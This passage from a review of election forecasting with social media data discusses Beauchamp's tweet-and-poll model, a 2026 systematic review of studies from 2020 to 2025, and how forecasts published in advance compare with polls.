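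The most promising use of social media is to fill gaps in polling. During a US presidential campaign, pollsters survey a few swing states constantly and many other states hardly at all. Nick Beauchamp (2017) combined about 1,200 state polls from the 2012 race with more than 100 million tweets that he could assign to a state. He trained a model to identify which words became more common in a state when a candidate's poll numbers rose there. The model tracked polls left out of its training data well enough to estimate opinion on days and in states without polls.

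Suppose a state has a poll at 48 percent on October 1 and another at 50 percent on October 15. A straight line between them gives 49 percent on October 8. If tweets showed that the whole rise came right after a debate on October 3, a better estimate for October 8 would be 50 percent. This method uses polls to measure the level of support and tweets to date the change, since timing is what tweets record best. It still has to beat a forecast that fills the gap with national polls and the state's past vote, because states tend to move together.

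Beauchamp also criticized earlier work for lacking rigorous statistical tests, sensible benchmarks and tests on new data, according to Skoric and colleagues. Gayo-Avello had made largely the same criticisms four years earlier.

### Studies since 2020

In *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025. They found 448 records in three databases, read 133 papers in full and kept 80 that tested a model on a real election. Of these, 27 studied the United States and 15 India. Twitter accounted for 53 of the 66 uses of a social media platform.

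Advice from earlier reviews has had limited effect. Only 21 of the 80 studies combined different types of data, such as posts and polls, and the share did not grow over the period. Another 21 compared their predictions with the result only in words or charts, without a numerical measure of error. Of the studies that predicted vote shares or winners, half predicted only the winner. Gayo-Avello had advised against this because it hides how close the forecast came.

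Maruyama and Digiampietri also warn that "accuracy" can mean different things within one paper. A program may classify the tone of 92.9 percent of tweets correctly, but this doesn't show how often the election forecast is right. Their own review makes a similar mistake when it says O'Connor's study found a correlation of up to 80 percent with polls during the 2008 election, although that figure was for consumer confidence.

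How reviewers choose studies can add to publication bias. According to Maruyama and Digiampietri, *On the frontiers of Twitter data and sentiment analysis in election prediction* (Alvi and colleagues, 2023) drew on the first pages of search results and gave priority to highly cited papers. This would tend to favor studies that reported successful forecasts, since a striking success is likely to attract more citations than a failure.

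Most of this evidence comes from models fitted after the vote, and forecasts published in advance have so far done worse. The British forecast of 2015 missed by 5.1 points on average and the Argentine forecast of 2019 by 6.7, compared with an average error of 4.8 for vote shares in the 2020 meta-analysis. Two forecasts are too few to measure the gap, but its direction is the one Gayo-Avello's argument implies.

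Cerina's polls of X users for the 2024 US presidential election were also public before the vote. His final estimate of the national margin missed by about 3.5 points, compared with about 2.5 for the last polling averages, which had Kamala Harris ahead by about 1. His typical error on state margins was 7.3 points, or about 3.7 points per candidate, but he used the 2020 vote as well as the posts.
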